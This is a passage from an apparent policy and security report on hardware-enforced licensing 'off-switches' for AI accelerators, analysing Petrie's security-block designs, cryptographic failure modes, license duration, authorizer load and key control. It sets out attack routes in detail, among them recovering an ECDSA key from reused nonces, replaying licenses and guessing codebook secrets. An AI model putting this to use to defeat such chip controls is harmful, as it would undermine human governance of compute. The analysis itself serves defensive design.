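Keeping everything on the die makes the switch harder to attack. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor explain in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, that attacking a board is much cheaper than attacking a chip because the board's parts are between a hundred and a million times larger. It is also easier to work out what a signal on a board does than to find the right few transistors among billions. When Microsoft designed the Xbox One, it treated every exposed pin on the board as a target but didn't worry about attacks on the chips, because those would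 have cost more than several video games. Harrison and colleagues warn that attacks on the chip become realistic when the adversary is a nation-state.

The enclave attacks are more relevant to designs that put the switch in one module or a separate processor. If such a processor kept a secret that worked on many chips, stealing it once could unlock them all. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) raises the related concern that most proposals for securing packages with several dies rely on one central security die, which a dishonest manufacturer could compromise.

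An attacker may not need to touch the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors by taking over the small security processor inside the chip and then reading the secret from its fuses. This kind of attack would not defeat security blocks, because taking over the microcontroller that carries the licenses doesn't let an attacker forge them.

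#### Physical attacks were out of scope

Intel and AMD had never promised that their enclaves would withstand these attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Researchers often exclude physical attacks too. *BARE-AI* (2026), a design for detecting corrupted data inside AI chips, does not cover attacks that physically open the chip.

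This makes sense for a cloud company that guards its own servers. Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the TEE.fail attacker must also control the operating system, which is difficult for an outsider. But an off-switch has to resist the chip's owner, who controls both the building and the software. Chipmakers' experience with enclaves is therefore only weak evidence that they could build such a switch.

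Hardware is also hard to repair after an attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic. An update couldn't fix a flaw in a security block either, because the block is made of gates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that insecure AI chips might have to be replaced, and cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Replacing that year's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $45 billion to $60 billion (own calculation).

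## What if the cryptography or the random numbers fail?

A mathematical break in ECDSA would defeat every security block that relies on it, on every chip already sold, and no update could fix them. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and press reports place them in the family of methods that includes ECDSA. This makes a break seem less distant than it did when the worry was quantum computers.

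Petrie suggests adding blocks that don't depend on ECDSA or random numbers. They would help if every operation on the chip had to pass through more than one kind of block. However, one of the designs is weaker than Petrie calculates.

### A signature method made of gates

Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public key could sign licenses for every block that uses that pair of keys, without touching the chips. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips as a precaution against theft, but this attacker could repeat the calculation for each batch. Keeping the public key secret wouldn't help either, because anyone with a single signed license can narrow the key down to a few candidates.

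The authorizer might not notice forged licenses. A chip using them behaves like any other chip, and a thief would not have applied for real licenses, so a lack of applications would not reveal the forgery.

Most systems can recover from such a break by switching to another method. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives websites until March 15, 2027, to stop relying on certificate authorities (the organizations that vouch for websites' keys) that use ECDSA with the common 256-bit curve P-256. Websites get only about 100 days' notice, but they can install new certificates. A security block can't change its method or key, because both are built into its gates. The NSA (2026), the US agency for making and breaking codes, warns that hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and may need costly replacement.

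Designers could make the blocks updatable by storing the signature-checking program in rewritable memory. But each block would then need a way to tell a genuine update from a fake one, which takes another signature check that nobody can replace. Whoever controlled the updates could also remove the switch. A fixed block is safer against that, but its signature-checking method can't be changed.

### The December 2026 findings

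Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than a programming mistake in one product. They named no algorithms and gave no methods. They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to newer methods by the first half of 2027.

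Three days later, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Google's decision to drop P-256 fits that report, though Google doesn't give the weakness as its reason. It isn't public whether an attacker could forge ECDSA signatures, on which curves, or with what resources.

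That already counts against Petrie's main design. Petrie chose ECDSA partly because people had used and tested it extensively, but the weaknesses remained despite that testing. By Petrie's earlier estimate for licensing hardware, a manufacturer that started work on the blocks now would need two to four years to bring them to market. Customers would then use the chips for perhaps five more years, so the manufacturer would have to rely on ECDSA staying secure until at least 2033.

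Standards agencies were phasing out ECDSA anyway, because a large quantum computer could break it. FBK's *NIST, NCCoE, NSA* includes a timeline in which NIST, the US standards agency, disallows ECDSA at any key length after 2035. That timeline predates NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which covers the move from ECDSA and similar methods to quantum-resistant ones.

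### Quantum-resistant signatures

The joint statement says that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, which use different mathematics. Two of those standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are obvious candidates for a security block. ML-DSA uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA uses only hash functions. The table below gives sizes for the smallest version of each, from NIST's FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, with 256-bit ECDSA for comparison. The last column is this report's own calculation.

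| Method | Public key | Signature | Signatures for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 0.6 MB |
| ML-DSA | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 24 MB |
| SLH-DSA | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 79 MB |

The larger licenses are a minor nuisance, even for a data center that carries them in on a storage device, but the memory needed inside each block is a bigger problem. Petrie gives no size for a quantum-resistant block, but the standard allows a rough estimate. ML-DSA works on lists of 256 numbers, each 23 bits long, and a simple checker would hold two lists at a time. The checker would probably also have to store the signature, because it uses parts of the signature several times and the microcontroller could send different data the second time. Together, the lists and the signature take up about 31,000 bits (own calculation: 2 × 256 × 23 + 2,420 × 8).

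Storage alone for ML-DSA in 10,000 blocks would take 2.3% of an H100's transistors with compact memory at six transistors per bit, or 7.8% with flip-flops. The earlier estimate for the whole 256-bit ECDSA block was 0.9% to 1.8%. At the die prices assumed in that estimate, the ML-DSA storage would cost $7 to $56 per chip, so the lost space would be a bigger objection than the price of silicon. Putting ML-DSA in only a tenth of the blocks would cut the storage and its cost by a factor of ten.

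SLH-DSA may fit better, despite its huge signatures. The checker can process the signature in pieces and discard each one after use, so it might need only about 2,000 bits of storage, which would take up 0.5% of the chip if built from flip-flops. The hashing circuit would take up additional area. These are estimates based on the structure of the methods, and confirming them would require a finished circuit.

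#### Lattices have had a difficult month too

Anthropic also published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems in November. It exploits the extra structure that makes ML-DSA and another signature standard, FN-DSA, efficient. The attack doesn't break either standard. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it gains an advantage only when one of the method's dimensions is far larger than the 256, 512 or 1,024 used in the standards.

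Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) agrees that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, which were already impractical. But the group expects someone to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It recommends three precautions:

- using the highest security level that each application can support
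- combining methods based on different mathematics
- making each method easy to replace

The first recommendation would raise ML-DSA's signature from 2,420 bytes to 4,627. The second is the most useful for an off-switch and is close to what Petrie already proposes. A security block can't follow the last. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. A chip that can't change its algorithms therefore needs several from the start.

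### What weak random numbers would do

Sound signatures don't help if the nonces repeat, and the chance of a repeat rises quickly as the number of unpredictable bits falls. The table uses the earlier example of a million chips after five years, with 3.6 × 10^13 past licenses (own calculation):

| Unpredictable bits | Chance that a new nonce matches a past license |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1 in 10^25 |
| 64 | 1 in 500,000 |
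| 48 | 12% |
| 32 | practically certain |

An attacker could exploit 32-bit nonces using only their own licenses. An owner of 1,000 chips who saved every license for five years would have 36.5 billion, which would cover 99.98% of the 4.3 billion possible nonces. Storing one signature per nonce would take about 275 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. After a restart, the collection would contain licenses for all 10,000 blocks about one time in eight (own calculation: 0.9998^10,000 ≈ 0.13).

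A nonce can be 128 bits long and still have far fewer unpredictable bits. In the worst case, the noise source is stuck and the block produces the same nonce after every restart, so one license works forever. Combining several generators with XOR protects against one bad generator, but less well against a fault they share. If two oscillators synchronize and produce identical bits, XOR outputs only zeros. Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are hard to verify. A manufacturer could also plant a weakness deliberately, which a later section covers.

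#### The authorizer needs good random numbers too

ECDSA also needs random numbers outside the chip, because the secret number k has to be fresh for every signature. Suppose the authorizer uses the same k for two licenses, with message numbers z₁ and z₂. Both signatures then contain the same r, so the repeat is easy to spot, and the other halves are:

- s₁ = (z₁ + rd) / k
- s₂ = (z₂ + rd) / k

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key d and leaves k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂). The first equation then gives d = (s₁k − z₁) / r. Two licenses that share k are therefore enough to reveal the key that signs every license. Sony reused k when signing PlayStation 3 software, and a group of hackers showed in 2010 that this exposed its private key.

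An authorizer for a million chips would sign 20 billion licenses a day under Petrie's assumptions. If k had only 64 unpredictable bits, the first repeat would come after about six and a half hours (own calculation: √(π/2 × 2^64) ≈ 5.4 × 10^9 signatures). The standard solution is to calculate k from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random. The authorizer can also fix flaws in its own software, but not in the blocks.

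### Petrie's three alternative blocks

Each of Petrie's alternatives removes something that the main design depends on:

| Block | Needs secure public-key signatures | Needs random numbers | Stores a secret on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored counter | Yes | No | No |
| Shared key with AES | No | Yes | Yes |
| No cryptography | No | Yes | Yes |

#### A counter instead of random numbers

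The first alternative builds each nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licenses it has used. Block 17 might use the nonce (17, 5), then (17, 6). The pair never repeats, so the block doesn't need random numbers, but it has to keep the count stored when the power is off.

Petrie would store the count in antifuses, memory elements that can be written once, and use one per license. Daily licenses for five years would take 1,825, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000. At the two licenses a day that Petrie assumes elsewhere, the block would need 3,650. Each restart also uses up a license. When the antifuses run out, the block can never accept another license, so frequent restarts would shorten the chip's working life.

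Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable that supply. The count would then stay at 5, and license 5 would work again. To prevent this, the block should write the antifuse first, read it back, and raise the allowance only if the write succeeded. Cutting the high voltage would then stop the chip.

Another drawback of the counter is that an unused license stays valid while the power is off, so a thief who took the chip along with its next set of licenses could use them. In the main design, restarting the chip cancels any license that the owner hasn't loaded. With the counter, the authorizer would have to avoid issuing licenses ahead of time, which is easy because it can see the count in each request.

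#### A shared key with AES

The second alternative replaces the signature with AES and a shared 256-bit key. The block draws a nonce, the authorizer encrypts it, and the block encrypts it too and compares the results. Only someone with the key can produce a matching result.

This would survive a break in ECDSA, and probably attacks by quantum computers too. In *NIST PQC The Road Ahead*, NIST's Moody (2023) lists ECDSA as vulnerable to a large quantum computer but expects a less dramatic effect on AES. The best general quantum attack known roughly halves the effective key length, so a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps to break.

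The weakness is that both the chip and the authorizer hold the secret. An attacker might read it from the chip's antifuses, so Petrie gives every block a different key, which makes reading one block nearly worthless. The authorizer's copy is more dangerous, because someone who copied the whole file of keys could license every chip. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that file would hold 10 billion keys but take up only 320 gigabytes (own calculation: 10^10 × 32 bytes). The factory that writes the keys could also copy them, whereas in the main design it handles only a public key.

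Petrie pairs AES with random nonces, but AES would work equally well with the stored counter. A block using AES with the counter would not need public-key signatures or random numbers, so it would not share the main design's vulnerability to a failure of either.

#### No cryptography at all

The third alternative is closer to a codebook than a cipher. The factory writes 10,000 secret random bits into each block's antifuses and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce picks 50 positions, and a valid license contains the bits at those positions. There is no algorithm to break. (The bits could also come from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences.)

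Each license reveals up to 50 bits to anyone who sees it. Petrie therefore uses monthly licenses for these blocks and allows for about 100 in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half of the secret. Petrie reasons that an attacker would then know 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and have to guess the other 25. That takes 2^25 guesses, or about a year at one guess per second.

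This is too optimistic for the defender if each failed guess brings a fresh nonce. The number of unknown bits varies between nonces, and those with fewer unknown bits are much easier to guess. The attacker has a 1/2 chance of knowing each bit and, if it is unknown, a 1/2 chance of guessing it correctly. The chance of getting one bit right is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the chance for all 50 is (3/4)^50. On average the attacker needs about 1.8 million guesses, or 20 days at one per second, which is 19 times fewer than Petrie's figure (own calculation). A typical successful guess is for a nonce with only about 17 unknown bits.

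The attacker has to open many blocks, but can guess at all of them in parallel, and an open block keeps its allowance while it waits for the others. Opening all of 10,000 blocks would take about 200 days on average (own calculation: 20.4 × (ln 10,000 + 0.58)). The attack is slow, but it needs only software and would work on 10,000 chips at the same time.

The time an attack takes depends heavily on how much of the secret the attacker has learned. Someone who steals a new chip, before any of the secret has been revealed, would need about 36 million years per block. After 100 licenses, at most half of the bits would be revealed, and about 39% on average because random requests overlap. At that average, each block would take about two years. But an owner who plans to cheat can reach the worst case by sending the authorizer chosen positions instead of the block's own. The authorizer can't tell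 the difference, and 200 such requests would reveal the entire secret. It would therefore have to stop at 100 licenses per block, which gives an honest owner 60 monthly licenses and only 40 restarts in five years.

#### Repairing it

A larger secret solves the guessing problem. The table assumes one guess per second, a fresh nonce after each failure and a limit of 100 licenses (own calculation):

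| Secret bits | Bits per license | Revealed at worst | Average time to open one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 50% | 20 days |
| 15,000 | 75 | 50% | 74 years |
| 20,000 | 50 | 25% | 510 years |
| 20,000 | 100 | 50% | 99,000 years |

If we assume that an antifuse and its share of the supporting circuits take up as much space as one logic gate, 10,000 blocks with 20,000 bits each would take up 1% of an H100, compared with 0.5% for Petrie's version. The authorizer would have to store 25 megabytes per chip, or 25 terabytes for a million chips. The factory would have to write 200 million bits into each chip. Even at a million bits per second, that would take more than three minutes, a long time on an expensive tester. Using this design for only a tenth of the blocks would cut the area, storage and writing time to a tenth.

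A longer delay between guesses has almost no downside. At one guess per minute, the original version would withstand guessing for over three years per block. An honest owner would hardly notice the delay because each block needs only one license a month.

The block could also keep the same nonce until it received the right license, which would protect the chip as a whole better than any single block. An attacker could still restart the chip until one particular block drew an easy nonce, but each restart would also lock all the blocks already open. After any restart, about a tenth of the blocks would have at least 30 unknown bits, and each of these would take 17 years or more to unlock on average (own calculation: 2^30 ÷ 2 seconds).

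### Does mixing the blocks help?

The benefit of mixing block types depends on where each type is placed. Suppose a manufacturer makes half of the blocks in the earlier H100 layout ECDSA blocks with random nonces and the other half AES blocks with counters, and someone then breaks ECDSA.

If the manufacturer put only ECDSA blocks in half of the processors and on the shared paths those processors use, an attacker who could forge ECDSA licenses could run that half of the chip. The AES blocks in the other half would not prevent this, so mixing the two types would deny the attacker at most half of the chip's computing power.

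If every processor and every shared path had both an ECDSA block and an AES block, one after the other, forged ECDSA licenses alone would unlock nothing. To use the whole chip, the attacker would still have to physically defeat 4,700 AES blocks, half of the original 9,400. If the chance of defeating each block without damage were 0.999, the chance of defeating them all would rise from 0.008% to 0.9% (own calculation: 0.999^9,400 and 0.999^4,700). Breaking ECDSA would therefore make the physical attack much easier, but the attacker would still have to work on every chip in a laboratory.

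The manufacturer should therefore count the blocks of each kind on every path. Only the blocks that a break doesn't affect still protect the path. If ECDSA were broken, a path with 50 ECDSA blocks and one AES block would have one working block left. The different kinds also must not depend on the same components. If ECDSA and ML-DSA blocks drew their nonces from the same faulty generator, both would accept old licenses.

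Requiring every kind of block to accept a license makes the chip less reliable for honest owners. Suppose there are four kinds, and each kind has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it reject valid licenses. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one kind locks out every owner is 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single kind (own calculation: 1 − 0.99^4).

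## How long should a license last, and what happens when renewal fails?

No license length can both stop chips quickly and keep them running through a long outage. If a chip can run for two days without a connection, it can also run for two days after the authorizer decides to stop it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves the size of a license open. Petrie suggests licenses that last days, which looks reasonable for most data centers but is too slow for some emergencies and risky for a hospital.

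### An hour, a day or a month

The table assumes that the chips run at full speed and that each license arrives just as the last one runs out.

| License | Theft without a power cut | Cut cable | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | The thief gets up to an hour of work | Chips start to stop almost at once, and all stop within an hour | All chips stop within an hour |
| A day | Up to a day of work | Half of the chips stop within 12 hours | All chips stop within a day |
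| A month | Up to a month of work | Staff have time to carry licenses in by hand | Some chips run for another month |

The length of a license usually matters little in a theft, because thieves usually have to unplug the chip, which sets its allowance to zero. It does matter if someone seizes a whole data center and keeps the power on. It also matters in Petrie's 2024 firmware design, where the chip can store several unused licenses in memory that survives a power cut, so a thief would get those too. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licenses, they ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

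A month-long license is far too long in an emergency. If renewals were spread evenly over the month, 100,000 chips could still run for a total of 36 million chip-hours after the authorizer stopped renewing licenses. With day-long licenses the total would be 1.2 million, and with hour-long ones 50,000 (own calculation).

A large training job might stop sooner, when the first of its chips' licenses expires. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, explain that most such jobs need every GPU to work at the same time. But an owner who expected a halt could renew all the licenses together and keep the job running for a full license term.

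### Renewing early

An owner can renew before the allowance runs out. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, offers certificates that last six days. Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* advises websites to renew them every two to three days, which leaves at least three days to fix the problem if a renewal fails.

A chip could keep a reserve in the same way. Suppose the owner renews whenever the allowance falls to R, and each license adds L. The chip then survives any outage shorter than R, and it stops at most R + L after the last license. With a reserve of two days (own calculation):

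| Each license adds | Longest time before the chip stops |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 hours |
| 12 hours | 60 hours |
| 2 days | 4 days |
| 30 days | 32 days |

Small licenses on top of a reserve are therefore better than one large license. But making them shorter than 12 hours gains little and multiplies the authorizer's work.

An owner preparing for a cutoff would try to fill the counter, so the authorizer should plan for chips to keep running until they use up a full counter. The 48-bit counter in the earlier example holds 43 hours of work at full speed. A two-day reserve would need 49 bits, which hold 87 hours, and a one-month reserve would need 53 bits (own calculation). The manufacturer has to choose the counter's size before making the chip.

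The authorizer can still shorten licenses later if the signed message specifies how much each one adds. Let's Encrypt is similarly shortening its certificate lifetimes. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose 90 days in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automatic renewal and long enough for people to renew by hand. Now that automation is common, it plans to cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

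### Restarts, repairs and blackouts

Accelerators restart often enough for the power-on reset to matter. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Failures of the links between GPUs, and of the small processor that manages each GPU, usually required a GPU reset or help from staff. Together, these failures occurred about once every 34 days on each machine (own calculation from the two published rates). Most of the machines had four GPUs.

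Some failures don't involve a reset. *Leto* (2026), a system for recovering from failures during training, cites figures from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. Such a restart wouldn't affect the allowance. Petrie doesn't say what should happen when software resets a chip that still has power. Keeping the allowance would avoid a renewal, but designers would have to ensure that an attacker couldn't use the reset to disturb the counter.

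With a working connection, the extra renewals are a minor burden. If each of a million chips restarted once a month, the authorizer would get about 33,000 requests a day on top of the two million scheduled ones (own calculation). The owner would hardly notice a wait of a few seconds, since repairs take much longer, with one recovery on Delta taking 23 hours.

Restarts cause longer delays in a data center with no outside connection. The chip generates its nonce only after the restart, so staff can't fetch the license in advance. If a courier left once a day, a restarted chip would wait 12 hours on average, plus the travel time. At one restart a month, the chip would lose at least 1.7% of its working time (own calculation). Petrie's blocks with stored counters would avoid the wait if the authorizer accepted the risk of theft and signed the next few counts in advance.

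Giving every chip a small allowance at startup would be convenient, but a thief could get a new allowance by restarting the chip. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, report that Meta needs six minutes to restart a large training job. If the allowance covered ten minutes of work, a thief who restarted as quickly could use the chips for ten of every 16 minutes.

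When power returned after a blackout, a data center with 100,000 chips would send a billion nonces at once. An authorizer with twice the capacity it needs for a million chips would take about 65 minutes to sign them while keeping up with renewals for the other 900,000. If all million chips had lost power, it would take six hours (own calculation). The network and the authorizer have to be running before the chips can get licenses, so the authorizer shouldn't depend on the same power supply or on any chips that need its licenses.

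### The authorizer's workload

At two licenses per block per day, a million chips need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second (own calculation: 2 × 10^10 ÷ 86,400). Hourly renewal would require 2.8 million a second and monthly renewal about 3,900. Each figure would triple if three governments had to sign every license separately.

That is a lot by the standards of existing signing services. Let's Encrypt's *10 years* reports that the organization often issued ten million certificates a day in late 2025, or about 116 a second. The authorizer would have to sign 2,000 times as often. A closer comparison is the service that told browsers whether a certificate was still valid. It received about 50,000 requests a second at the start of 2025, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* by ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt. However, that service could send many users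 the same stored answer, whereas every license is different.

The load still looks manageable. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without revealing the key. If one module could make 10,000 signatures a second, the authorizer would need 24 of them, plus spares. Let's Encrypt ran its service on three racks in two locations and expected to spend about $4.5 million in 2025. Even a much larger service would cost little compared with a million accelerators.

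Bandwidth isn't a problem either, since some home internet connections are faster than renewal would require. At 160 kilobytes per chip per renewal, the nonces from all million chips would average 30 megabits a second, and the ECDSA signatures sent back would average about 120 megabits a second (own calculation).

#### One signature for many nonces

The authorizer could cut the load by a factor of 10,000 if it signed once per chip. The signature would have to cover all the chip's nonces and still let each block check its own nonce.

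A Merkle tree lets one signature cover the nonces of several blocks. With four nonces, A, B, C and D, the microcontroller hashes A with B, hashes C with D, and then hashes the two results together. The authorizer signs only the final hash. To check the license, the block that drew A needs B and the hash of C and D. It hashes A with B, hashes the result with the hash of C and D, and checks that the signature matches the final hash. An old license fails because the block's new nonce isn't in the old tree.

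With 10,000 nonces, the tree has 14 levels. Each block receives the signature and about 450 bytes of hashes, and does 14 extra hashing steps. It also needs a hash circuit or program, which most ECDSA checkers already have, and some memory for the current result. Storing 256 bits in flip-flops in every block would use about 0.06% of an H100 (own calculation: 256 × 5 gates × 4 transistors × 10,000 ÷ 80 billion). Each block would still draw its own nonce and make its own decision.

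| For a million chips, renewed twice a day | One signature per block | One signature per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures per second | 230,000 | 23 |
| Data out of each chip per renewal | 160 kB | 32 bytes |
| Data into each chip per renewal | 640 kB | 64 bytes |

The saving would be even greater with quantum-resistant signatures, since the chip would need one SLH-DSA signature of about 8 kilobytes instead of 79 megabytes of signatures. A smaller output also leaves less room to hide stolen data, which a later section covers.

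The authorizer can't tell from a single hash how many nonces it covers, so an owner could put the nonces of many chips into one large tree and run them all on one chip's license. To limit this, the blocks should accept only trees with exactly 14 levels. Such a tree has room for 16,384 nonces, so the owner could still use the spare places to run 16 chips on licenses for ten (own calculation). A chip with exactly 16,384 blocks would have no spare places, except those of processors the manufacturer had switched off. The authorizer could also ask for the full list of nonces and count them, which would bring the outgoing data back to 160 kilobytes but keep the other savings.

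### Accidental shutdowns

Using thousands of blocks makes the switch harder to defeat, but it also makes an honest owner's chip more likely to halt by mistake. If a failure in any one of 10,000 blocks can halt the chip, and the blocks fail independently with probability q per year, the chance of a false halt in a year is 1 − (1 − q)^10,000, or about 10,000q when q is small. To keep false halts below one chip in 1,000 per year, q must be below one in ten million.

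A target of 0.001 false halts per accelerator per year is strict compared with how often accelerators already fail. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or 0.18 times a year. Meta's figures are slightly higher. Quirk and colleagues give one failure per 20,000 hours for a tray of two GPUs, or 0.22 per GPU per year, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs, or 0.29 per GPU per year. Meeting the target would make false halts at least 175 times rarer than ordinary failures (own calculations).

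| Yearly failure rate per block | False halts per year among 100,000 chips | Increase over Meta's 29,200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 34% |

If a new license or a restart fixes the problem, a failure rate of one in a million might be good enough. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a conventional job on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes, so a job with 1,000 extra halts a year would lose about a week of training time. Their method restarts only the affected part of the job, which cuts the pause to three minutes. Permanent failures are more expensive. At one in a million, an owner of a million $30,000 chips would lose $300 million worth of them a year, compared with $30 million at one in ten million (own calculation).

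Retrying failed renewals makes permanent failure less likely. A block renewed twice a day goes through 730 renewals a year, so to meet the stricter target, no more than about one renewal in seven billion could fail permanently. If each attempt failed once in 10,000 tries, independently of the others, all three of three attempts would fail only once in a trillion renewals (own calculation). Allowing time for retries is another reason to renew before the allowance is nearly gone.

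Faults in the allowance itself are harder to handle, because some protections against tampering make false halts more likely. If a block stores two copies of the allowance and a stray particle flips a bit in one, the block has no way to identify the correct copy, and the safe response is to stop. With three copies, it could use the value that two of them share. A third 48-bit copy in every block would add only about 0.01% to an H100 (own calculation).

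Detectors that reset the allowance during a voltage disturbance could halt a whole data center at once. Power fluctuations from a tornado led to one of the eight system-wide outages Cui and colleagues list for Delta. The calculations above don't cover such events because they assume that blocks fail independently.

### When the authorizer or the network goes down

Three of Delta's eight outages came from network problems, and the authorizer can fail too. On May 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing any certificates after it learned that some of those linking its new root keys to its old ones lacked a required field, according to its report *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026), a copy of the status updates, shows that the stoppage lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC. Most websites weren't affected because they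 already had valid certificates. If a chip authorizer had stopped for that long, hour-long licenses without a reserve would have run out on every busy chip.

NVIDIA handles license failure more gently in its software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Each machine gets a license over the network when it starts and keeps it until it shuts down. According to NVIDIA, an unlicensed machine slows down in stages, and CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run on the GPU, stops working after 24 hours. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* lists a clock that disagrees with the license server's as a common cause of failure. Security blocks avoid that problem because they count operations instead of time, but they can't have a similar grace period because a thief could restart it at will.

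Chips also need a second way to get licenses. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices, and NVIDIA already lets staff install a license file locally on machines without a network connection. For 10,000 chips, a 10-megabit-per-second satellite link would take about 21 minutes to send the nonces and 85 minutes to receive the licenses. With one signature per chip, both would take less than a second (own calculation). The owner should test the backup regularly, because staff may not have time to learn how to use it during an outage before the reserve runs out.

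### Losing the keys

Unlike an outage, losing the private key can stop chips permanently. If the public key is hardwired into the chips and nobody has the matching private key, every chip that uses it will stop when its allowance runs out. For a million chips at $30,000 each, the loss would be $30 billion.

Even experts lose keys. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key needed to count the votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that one trustee lost their part and the association had to cancel the result. The association decided to rerun the election with a system that needs only two of the three parts. An authorizer that lost its key couldn't start again like that with chips it had already licensed.

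Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of losing their part in a given year, independently of the others (own calculation):

| Parts needed | Chance per year of losing the whole key |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% |

Requiring two of three holders instead of all three makes loss about 100 times less likely, but it lets two dishonest holders act without the third. Requiring three of five prevents two holders from acting alone and makes loss even less likely. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different parts of the world, though each backup is one more thing to steal, a risk covered in the next section. Petrie also suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips as a precaution against theft, which would also limit how many chips the loss of one key could stop.

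### Hospitals and air traffic control

Even a short false halt could be dangerous for some users. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's GPUs are in CT scanners, MRI machines and the radar systems that track aircraft. That is a good reason not to put off-switches in every GPU, but a weaker objection to putting them in large AI accelerators, since most scanners don't contain those. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

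However, a hospital might rely on an AI service that runs on such accelerators in a distant data center. The hospital could keep a simpler backup system on site, or the service could run in two data centers with separate power and network connections. Both data centers would still fail if the authorizer stopped issuing licenses or lost its key, unless the second used chips with a different authorizer or no off-switch.

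Longer licenses would help such a service through a network failure but not through a blackout, because the allowance would still fall to zero when the chips lost power. Accelerators for critical services could instead use only blocks with stored counters, and the operator could keep 30 one-day licenses for each chip in a safe. The chips could then restart without contacting anyone. A thief who stole both the chips and the licenses could run the chips for a month.

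## Who would control the switch, and why do chipmakers and governments object?

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. An authorizer in Washington could stop a data center in Brazil by ignoring its requests, and a thief who copied the key could run smuggled chips for years. Dividing the key among several parties makes it harder to steal, but it can let a single party stop everyone's chips. Nvidia opposes any such switch, and China has accused the company of already having one. The chip security bill before the US Congress wouldn't require one.

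### What a thief could do with the key

Someone who stole the private key could start chips but not stop them, because Petrie's design has no message that lowers a chip's allowance. The thief could sell licenses to smugglers for as long as the chips lasted, since the public key is permanent.

Keeping the key secret doesn't protect against sabotage, because an attacker doesn't need the key to stop the chips. The attacker would only have to keep the authorizer offline until the chips' reserves ran out, or destroy its signing devices and their backups.

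A government could force the authorizer to license a favored company or to ignore a rival's requests, and it could pass off the refusal as an outage.

### Splitting the key

If three governments wanted to share control, each could have its own public key in every block, and the block would check their three signatures one after another. This needs little extra circuitry, but the list of members could not be changed once the chip was made.

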